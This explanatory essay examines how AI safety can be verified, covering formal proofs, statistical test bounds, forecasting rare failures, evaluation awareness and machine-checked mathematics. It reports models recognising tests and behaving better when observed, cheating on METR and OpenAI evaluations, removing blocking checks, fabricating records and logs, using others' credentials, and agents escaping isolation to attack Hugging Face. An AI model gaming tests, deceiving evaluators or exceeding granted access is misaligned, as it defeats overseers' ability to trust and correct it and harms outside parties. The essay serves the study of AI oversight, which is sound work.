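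*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that can avoid most of this work by considering a unit's two cases separately only when necessary. Its test case was prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which made it roughly ten times larger than the networks earlier methods could analyse. The researchers proved, among other properties, that a network wouldn't give "clear of conflict" as its preferred advice when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. The proof covered every combination of distances, angles and speeds within the stated limits.

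Many newer tools calculate bounds instead. For the water tower, a tool could calculate a figure that h + u can't fall below at any level from 10 to 13. It would probably use a rough bound, which is quicker to calculate than an exact one, and might get 12.4, which doesn't settle whether h + u always reaches 13. The tool then splits the range in two and tries again. If it gets 13.1 for the lower half and 13.3 for the upper half, it has proved that the network obeys this part of the rule.

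Researchers compare such tools in an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool scores 10 points for proving a property or finding a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The 2026 competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

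That comparison makes progress look faster than it has been, because the properties that the tools try to prove are often very narrow. A typical one is that a network will keep giving one particular picture the same label if its pixels change slightly. A network's presence in the competition also doesn't mean that the tools can prove much about it, because a tool that runs out of time simply scores nothing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team in the previous year's competition added a statistical method that copes better with large networks but provides only probabilistic guarantees. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

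Frontier models are much larger. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) puts the number of parameters in modern networks in the billions or trillions, and a model with a trillion would be about 7,000 times the size of VGG-16. Faster tools might eventually handle networks that large, but engineers would still have to specify a property to prove. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so engineers can easily define "straight ahead and approaching" as a range of numbers. Nobody knows how to define, in terms of inputs and outputs, every conversation in which a chatbot helps someone make a nerve agent.

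In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, described a way to avoid analysing the network. An automated tool turned what a network had learned into ordinary code, which his group could prove correct, although the task was only adding numbers.

### Proofs about models and facts about the world

Even a proof about a whole network is about a mathematical description of it. Many verification tools assume that numbers have unlimited precision, but computers round them, so a network can occasionally do something that a tool has proved impossible. The competition's organisers revised their rules in 2026 to deal with such borderline cases, though Ladner and colleagues admit that the revision doesn't completely solve the problem. A model of people will usually differ from reality much more than a model of a network does.

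Andrew Dickson based his criticism on this difference in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to prove that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. Dickson cited figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to 40 per cent.

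Dickson thought biology would be harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI that could verify that the risk of harm from a given DNA sequence was below some limit. Dickson argued that predicting precisely what a new virus would do requires simulating the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly said in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

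A commenter on Dickson's post objected that he had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the real one. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, and a machine can compare an order with a list of known sequences without simulating a person. This is a good reply for known pathogens such as smallpox, but a list offers little protection against a virus an AI has just invented, and such viruses are one of the main reasons to worry about advanced AI in biology.

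Harm is also hard to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, using the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers could forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to discover what it believes. They could instead choose something easier to measure, such as complaints, but a capable system might game that measure, as the hospital scheduler did with its waiting list.

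Even when the whole environment is software, proving that a program is secure can be much easier than proving that it's harmless. Another of Dickson's commenters imagined a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to a database on somebody else's computer and crashes it by triggering a fault that nobody knows about. The developers could have proved that the program did exactly what they intended and that no attacker could take it over. To prove that it would never damage another system, they would have needed to know about every fault in every system it might contact.

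Proponents such as Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. This is an advantage over a long record of tests, whose assumptions can be hard to identify. The same researchers also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately. That doesn't quite follow, because the AI needs only one plan that works and can try another if the first fails, while a guarantee has to cover every way it could cause harm.

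In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied that engineers can avoid the limits set by Rice's theorem by designing systems that are easy to verify. Omohundro is mainly concerned with protecting infrastructure from AI, rather than proving that an AI will behave well. For example, secure chips could limit how much computing power an AI can use. A commenter objected that a hostile AGI might build its own infrastructure somewhere hidden, and Omohundro agreed that this was potentially a huge problem.

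Dickson also raised a more practical difficulty. Someone who receives a proof about a machine has to know that the machine in front of them matches the one in the proof, with no defects or secret alterations. The user of an online chatbot can't even look at the machine. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that reveals tampering, but a regulator would still need to inspect how the manufacturer made it.

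### The programme in 2026

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is probably Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with Dalrymple as its first director. Its budget is £59 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the Oxford projects aimed to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries to help balance the power grid. Companies had avoided the project's AI method because it lacked safety guarantees.

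The programme has since changed direction. Its director, Ammann, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She explains that the programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues describe. She now considers a timely international consensus less likely. ARIA has cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

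Ammann attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and to international politics, so it isn't evidence that a gatekeeper can't work. But Dickson's objections are also weakest in cybersecurity, since a program's code already describes much of what it does precisely. Ammann cites seL4, a small, formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a real helicopter. Proofs like this have traditionally taken enormous work, which AI is starting to reduce. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays an Ars Technica report, describes a four-week project in which AI agents helped prove security properties of the messaging service Signal. The proofs didn't cover the whole app, and people still provided input and reviewed the work at key stages.

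Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but doubted that it would soon help much with modelling the world or specifying harm. The Signal project is consistent with his view, because cryptographers already knew what the protocol was supposed to guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but warns that it's no substitute for work on AI safety. Secure software would limit the damage a badly aligned AGI could do, but wouldn't make the AGI better aligned.

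### Asking for a machine instead

Hollander (2025), who led the creation of three standards for testing complex systems, suggests that people ask an AGI to design a machine that does a particular job and nothing else, instead of asking the AGI to do the job itself. People would then have less to validate. The machine could be a driverless car or, more ambitiously, a system for curing cancer. The machine can't improve itself freely, and every new version has to pass the same checks as the first. He calls this approach the V&V Method, after verification and validation.

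The checks are mainly simulations rather than proofs. For a driverless car, engineers might list 8 kinds of weather, 50 road layouts and 25 things that other drivers might do, which makes 10,000 combinations. If the simulator has run 9,000 of them, its coverage is 90 per cent. This figure helps engineers find gaps in their testing, but only among the situations they have listed. If nobody listed a mattress falling off a lorry, failing to test for it won't lower the score. People then review the evidence and can block the machine's use.

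The method's great advantage is that car makers and other industries already work this way. It also avoids having to specify everything humanity wants, since a car needs only a specification for driving. But an AGI still designs the machine, and Hollander acknowledges that his method relies on that AGI being obedient. A deceptive AGI could design a car that passes every listed test but fails in a situation that the AGI has noticed and the engineers haven't. If the engineers instead demanded a proof they could check, they wouldn't need to trust the AGI's reasoning, but they would still have to make sure the specification and world model were right.

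Aguirre wants governments to prevent companies from building AGI, which combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and to encourage powerful tools that people can control instead. Hollander is more concerned with what to do if companies build AGI anyway, and hopes his method would give researchers time to work on unsolved problems such as deception. Neither approach would produce a gold-standard AGI. A machine that cured cancer would be enormously valuable, but its success would be little evidence of how the AGI that designed it would behave if people let it act freely.

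### Why an agent can't simply trust its successors

Hollander's rule that people check every new version works only while people can keep up. Turner wants a system that pursues its goal forever, so the system will probably have to approve some changes to itself. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that approving such changes causes a problem even for an agent that reasons perfectly.

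Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to switch on a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. The successor will think of actions that the agent can't foresee, so the agent can't check them individually. It might instead reason that the successor will be safe because it will do only what T proves to be safe, and whatever T proves is true. But this argument requires the agent to prove from T that whatever T proves is true, which it can't do.

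Logicians write □P for "T proves P". To trust its successor, the agent needs to prove □P → P, meaning "if T proves P, then P is true", for every P of the form "this action is safe". Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T proves □P → P, then T also proves P. The agent therefore can't show that a proof of an action's safety would be reliable unless T already proves that the action is safe, which is no help with actions the agent hasn't thought of.

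Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and we add the axiom that P is false. The enlarged set of axioms proves that T doesn't prove P. But if T doesn't prove P, adding "P is false" to T can't cause a contradiction, so the enlarged set proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. T therefore contradicts "P is false", which means that T proves P.

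An agent can get around the problem by giving its successor weaker axioms. Let T₁ consist of T₀ and the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉, which can trust one that uses T₈. Each successor can prove less than the one before, and after ten successors the sequence has no weaker theory left. Researchers have found more elaborate versions in which every generation can use the same axioms, but these provide weaker guarantees than the agent originally wanted.

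Agents can also trust their successors too much. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares described how this can happen in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014). Suppose an agent has to press a button one day, but it doesn't matter when. If it can prove that its successor will make sure somebody presses the button, it can leave the job until tomorrow. The successor and every agent after it can reason the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

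Probabilities may help a system trust judgements it can't prove correct, much as people trust their colleagues without proving that all their colleagues' beliefs are true. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and, in a precise sense, learns to trust its own future judgements. But the algorithm needs far too much computing power to be practical, and it makes predictions rather than choosing actions.

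The obstacle also doesn't arise if the successor has to pass a fixed check that the first agent can fully understand. A new controller for the water tower could be far more sophisticated than the old one, but the old certificate still applies as long as h + u stays between 13 and 90. The proof depends only on how much water the pump adds, so it doesn't require trust in the new controller's reasoning. Turner's system would need a similar check for everything that affects people's interests, including in unforeseen situations, and no one has found one that simple.

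## What passing tests can show

When developers can't prove that a system is safe, they usually test it on many tasks, look for failures, and infer from the results how it will behave when people use it. This assumes that the system will behave in use as it did in the tests. Even when that is true, passing every test doesn't prove that the system is safe.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose a company wants to know how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice. It tests the chatbot on n questions drawn at random from those its users ask, and finds no dangerous answers. Let p be the chance that an answer is dangerous. If failures are independent, the chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ.

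The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians often set the limit at the value of p that would produce a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 passes, the company can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chatbot would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

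Three million passes put the rate below one in a million. But if people use the chatbot a billion times a day, that still allows about 1,000 dangerous answers a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show this. The company would need about 1.1 trillion questions without a failure, or three years of use, to show that the chatbot fails less than once a year on average.

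The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this particular chatbot is below the limit. That probability also depends on what people believed before the tests. Someone who initially considered every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely would, after n passes, put the chance of passing another n tests at (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about a half. After three million passes, this person would therefore see about an even chance of at least one failure in the next three million uses, which the public would get through in just over four minutes. Most developers know enough about their system to be more optimistic, but that optimism comes partly from something other than the tests.

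If the chatbot fails a test and the company retrains it, then strictly speaking the count has to start again, because the retrained chatbot is a different system.

### Ultra-high reliability

Aircraft engineers have already faced this problem. Software that controls a plane may be allowed no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test such software. A system that only just met the requirement would fail about once in ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

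AI companies can run far more copies than aircraft makers can, and a million copies would cut the wait to about 14 months. But as Butler and Finelli noted, testers also have to determine whether each output is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. Checking three million chatbot answers at one minute each would take one person about 28 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore often use another AI model as the judge, and any failure the judge misses counts as a pass.

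One possible shortcut is to extrapolate from how a program improves as programmers remove its faults. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault would cause failures less often than the one before, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

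Another shortcut is to have several teams write the same program separately, then use the answer that most versions give. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But it is hard to show that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli described an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Shared blind spots, like the one the two laboratories' tests might have in the earlier example, therefore occur in practice. A long test without joint failures wouldn't prove independence either. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years and probably never see it happen.

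In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining tests with other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, would raise the level of reliability engineers could justify, but not by enough. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that their discussions had started with safety-critical systems that were supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level of safety, while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

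Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing would take only 16 days. An AI that advised a central bank once a month wouldn't qualify, because its testers would need a realistic economy for every test and a way to tell good advice from bad, and they couldn't provide either in a tenth of a second.

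The software may still be reliable. Planes fly safely with software whose failure rate nobody has measured directly. But for the system Turner wants, even one failure could be too many, and a clean test record can't come close to ruling one out.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

The 3/n bound uses only the number of passes, so a test the model nearly failed counts the same as one it passed easily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the near-failures as well. A language model's answers are partly random, so a model that safely refuses a question 9,999 times might give a dangerous answer the next time. The paper calls the chance that a particular question gets a dangerous answer the question's *elicitation probability*. Researchers can estimate it by asking the question many times, or sometimes calculate it directly from the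 probabilities the model gives to each possible word.

Most questions have a tiny elicitation probability, and most of the danger comes from the few with the largest. A company that samples more questions will tend to find a riskier one, much as a longer record of a river's height will tend to include a higher flood. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

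and assume that the score of the riskiest question rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and then extend it.

In an example with invented numbers, the method might give:

| Number of questions | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
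| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Between the first two rows, the number of zeros falls by a third, from six to four. The forecast assumes that the equivalent figure will fall by another third with each tenfold increase in questions. This gives the company a reason to expect some dangerous answers, even if it has not seen any so far.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Underestimates give developers a false sense of security, and their method underestimated the worst risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the scores. They also gave a model 100,000 different sets of background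 instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

This improves on counting passes because developers get a warning before anything goes wrong. But it doesn't remove Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolation, which is that a reliability model can fit measurable failure rates and still be wrong about much lower ones. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested, because checking a forecast for billions would have cost too much. Also, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten can be very useful for deciding which fault to fix next, but not for certifying that a system is safe.

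Developers can also search for failures deliberately. OpenAI gives AI agents a great deal of computing power to look for misbehaviour in its models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), these agents found models that had used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and fabricated records without telling the user. Such a search finds faults that a random sample would probably miss. But its results depend on how good the searchers are, and RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* notes that the results don't show how often the problems occur in real use. The 3/n bound also doesn't apply when a search finds nothing, because the searchers' tasks aren't a random sample of those that users set.

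Jones and colleagues assume that test questions and real ones come from the same source. They acknowledge that people who want to misuse a model may change their questions after seeing how it responds. A more serious problem arises if the system itself can tell test questions from real ones.

### When a system can recognise the test

In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Repeating the test would have made the cars look consistently clean. An AI system could also recognise when it was being tested and behave differently, even if nobody had programmed it to.

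Suppose inspectors think a system has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, and their test catches 90 per cent of misaligned systems and passes every aligned one. Of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be misaligned, and 10 of those would pass along with the 900 aligned systems. Passing the test therefore lowers the chance that a system is misaligned from 10 per cent to 10 in 910, or about 1.1 per cent.

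Now suppose misaligned systems usually recognise the test and pass it 95 per cent of the time. Then 95 of them pass along with the 900 aligned ones, and the chance is 95 in 995, or about 9.5 per cent. The inspectors have learned almost nothing. In general, if m is the chance of misalignment before the test, the chance after a pass is

m × b / [m × b + (1 − m) × a]

where b is the chance that a misaligned system passes and a is the chance that an aligned one does. A pass is reassuring only to the extent that b is smaller than a.

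Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because the systems that recognise it would keep passing, like those with the undetectable fault at the two laboratories. The 3/n bound would fall with each repetition and still be correct, but only for how the systems behave when they recognise a test.

### How often models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers often measure it by reading the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the rate of such remarks in alignment tests rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during training meant to improve o3's abilities, before any safety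 training. No one had trained the model on alignment tests. In tests of ability, the rate remained zero.

Some evaluators now consider their own results unusable because models recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic didn't publish full results from three test scenarios involving extreme situations such as blackmail, because Claude Haiku 4.5 had recognised all three as tests, according to the system card published with the model (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

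A model can also recognise a test without saying so. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report the results:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
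| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Someone who read only the models' reasoning would have thought the newer one was much less aware of tests. Asking a model whether it was being tested may prompt it to consider the possibility, so the first row doesn't show exactly what it recognised at the time. Still, the two measures moved in opposite directions, so a low rate of spontaneous remarks about being tested is weak evidence that a test worked.

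How much of a model's reasoning researchers can see also matters. In one experiment, *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear signs of awareness in 5.1 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning but only 2.6 per cent of the summaries. Some of the rates are low. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test less than 5 per cent of the time in every condition, perhaps partly because the experiment didn't test for dramatic misbehaviour.

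Evaluation awareness is nevertheless rising in frontier models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43 per cent of its audit conversations, recognition of a test appeared to affect what the model did, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. The audit used the model's internals as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the card gives little idea of whether the effect made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Chinese models were also catching up with American ones. In June 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that their awareness had risen from near zero within a few months.

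Test designers can remove some clues that a scenario is a test, such as invented names or tools that give inconsistent answers. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that others may be unavoidable. Many worrying risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to an AI. A model that normally corrects spreadsheets has good reason to suspect a test if it suddenly appears to be in charge of a power station, however realistic the simulation is.

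### Changing what a model believes

Evaluation awareness does no harm if a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. To find out, researchers have to change the model's beliefs about its situation and see whether its behavior changes.

Donnelly and colleagues showed how easily a sentence can change recognition. They trained an open model on 164,470 invented documents about a family of AI models that add the symbol § to an answer when they believe they are being tested. They then trained it not to mention tests in its reasoning. The symbol let them see what the model apparently believed. They gave it several kinds of prompt, first telling it only that it belonged to this family, then adding that the conversation was a test:

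| Type of prompt | Symbol without the extra sentence | Symbol with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Real users' conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Opportunities to misbehave as an agent (Agentic Misalignment) | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The model almost always recognised exam questions, but hardly ever recognised harmful requests until the researchers told it about the test. The last row suggests that the symbol is an imperfect sign of recognition, since the model left it out even when they had told it about the test. The experiment also doesn't show whether recognition made the model behave better.

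In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable models a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs without the line and 53 per cent with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. peralice called the work very tentative, and this comparison used only one task. But if the result holds up, an obvious test of Fable 5.2 would have missed about four-fifths of the cheating.

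Results from other studies are mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite the work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, in which adding or removing remarks about tests in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions, and a 2026 study of open models, in which similar changes had little or no effect. The effect probably depends on the model and on what it stands to gain. In one of OpenAI's experiments, researchers told o3 that it was in a test and that a score above a certain level would stop the company from releasing it. The model reasoned more and more about the test as training progressed. This increase didn't appear when they said instead that a score *below* that level would stop the release.

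That experiment used a test of ability, where a model has a motive to do badly. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model might hide a dangerous skill to avoid restrictions. It adds that in a test of behaviour, a model might act more honestly than usual to be released. A developer could therefore underestimate what a model can do and overestimate how well it will behave.

A model can also misjudge what a test is for. In November 2026, two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how well six models heeded warnings in a test and in similar real programming work. According to Infobae, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' output mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding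 warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they took the warning for a trick they were supposed to resist. Hsu and Arnesen cautioned that the test and real cases were only approximately matched.

This result is good news about those six models, but it makes tests harder to interpret. Aligned systems always passed in the earlier example. Suppose instead that they often misunderstand the test and pass only 60 per cent of the time, while misaligned systems work out what the inspectors want and pass 95 per cent of the time. By the formula, a pass then raises the chance of misalignment from 10 to about 15 per cent. Inspectors can't tell whether a pass is evidence for or against alignment until they know how each kind of system would respond, which is much of what they were testing to find out.

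### One model and three scores

Cheating can make even a test of ability hard to score. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model with a time horizon of two hours can complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test to learn about hidden checks or extract the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

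The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Each treatment has a drawback. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the model look less able than it is, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives credit for a skill the task wasn't meant to measure. Leaving out such attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which were the most informative. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of others, based on further scores supplied by OpenAI and the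 general trend in AI.

Cheating doesn't always change a score so much. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions when it checked one of Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. It ran those problems again without the leaked answers, and the model solved eight of them properly. The score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. The developers of a test can't know how much cheating has changed a score until they have looked for it, and they can count only the cheating they detect.

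METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If future models misbehaved much less, METR said it might worry more, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI faced this uncertainty in its own research. In a test where models could falsify a log, o3's rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2 per cent late in its capability training to 0.7 per cent by release. The rate of its remarks about rewards and monitoring fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI couldn't yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or still had the wrong reasons and no longer wrote them down.

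### An evaluation that did not stay closed

All the calculations so far assume that testers control the test. In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of a test that measured how well AI agents, including some that used GPT-5.6 Sol, could exploit faults in software. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

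METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read material from about 1,300 runs. They had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis, and their data was missing a small part of the activity. So the exact figures may change, but there is little doubt that the agents communicated and that the attack took place.

The incident undermines several assumptions behind the 3/n bound. The bound treats each run as an independent trial, but agents that share methods can all succeed or fail together, so a thousand such runs might provide little more information than a few. The bound also requires an accurate record of each run. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records it examined, though only on a small scale. The test also harmed a company that wasn't taking part, although a test is supposed to reveal dangerous behaviour before it can hurt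 anyone.

In an initial scan of its own tests, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked anyone outside them. Developers can also isolate agents more strictly, mark suspect runs as invalid and remove impossible tasks. But strict isolation gives an agent one more clue that it is in a test, because a programmer's real assistant can download software, search the web and send messages. As systems become more capable, giving them realistic access becomes more dangerous, and they become more likely to notice when it is missing.

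## Checking work that people cannot judge unaided

Testers learn nothing from an AI system's answer unless someone can tell whether it is good, and this gets harder as systems become more capable. *Scalable oversight* means methods that help weaker judges supervise stronger systems. Most of these methods rely on the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it.

A sudoku might take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute. Now suppose an AI advises a government to start teaching children to read a year later. The effect on exam results will take a decade to appear, and the effect on careers will take even longer. Economists will then disagree about how the same children would have done under the old system. Judging this advice may be as hard as devising it, and bad advice could do a lot of harm before anyone noticed.

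Mathematical proofs, like sudoku solutions, are usually easier to check than to find. If people can safely rely on work they couldn't have done themselves, they will probably manage it first in mathematics.

### Machine-checked mathematics

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) described an attempt at ten research-level problems and warned that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". By October, the company had far more proofs than experts could easily review. It published 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model. They covered 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

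Many of the proofs also exist in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so people can know these proofs are valid without trusting the model or following its reasoning. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports Lean proofs for about 42 per cent of the main results.

OpenAI admitted that some of the other results could contain errors. Within a day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be right or fixable but some to contain possibly serious errors. Finding the errors may be slow. A mathematician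 writing in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) described a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

The model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the ones it failed to solve. The failures matter because a model that attempts enough problems will produce some wrong proofs that look right. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems and writes a wrong proof for each of the other 3,700. If reviewers catch 98 per cent of the wrong proofs, they will accept 74, so about a fifth of the 374 proofs they accept will be wrong. A wrong proof can't get past Lean by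 looking right, so the number of failed attempts wouldn't matter if Lean had checked every proof.

But Lean checks only that a proof establishes a formal statement. People still have to check that the statement means what they think it does. OpenAI's models often translate arguments into Lean themselves. In an announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the company said the model behind ten earlier results had also translated each argument into Lean.

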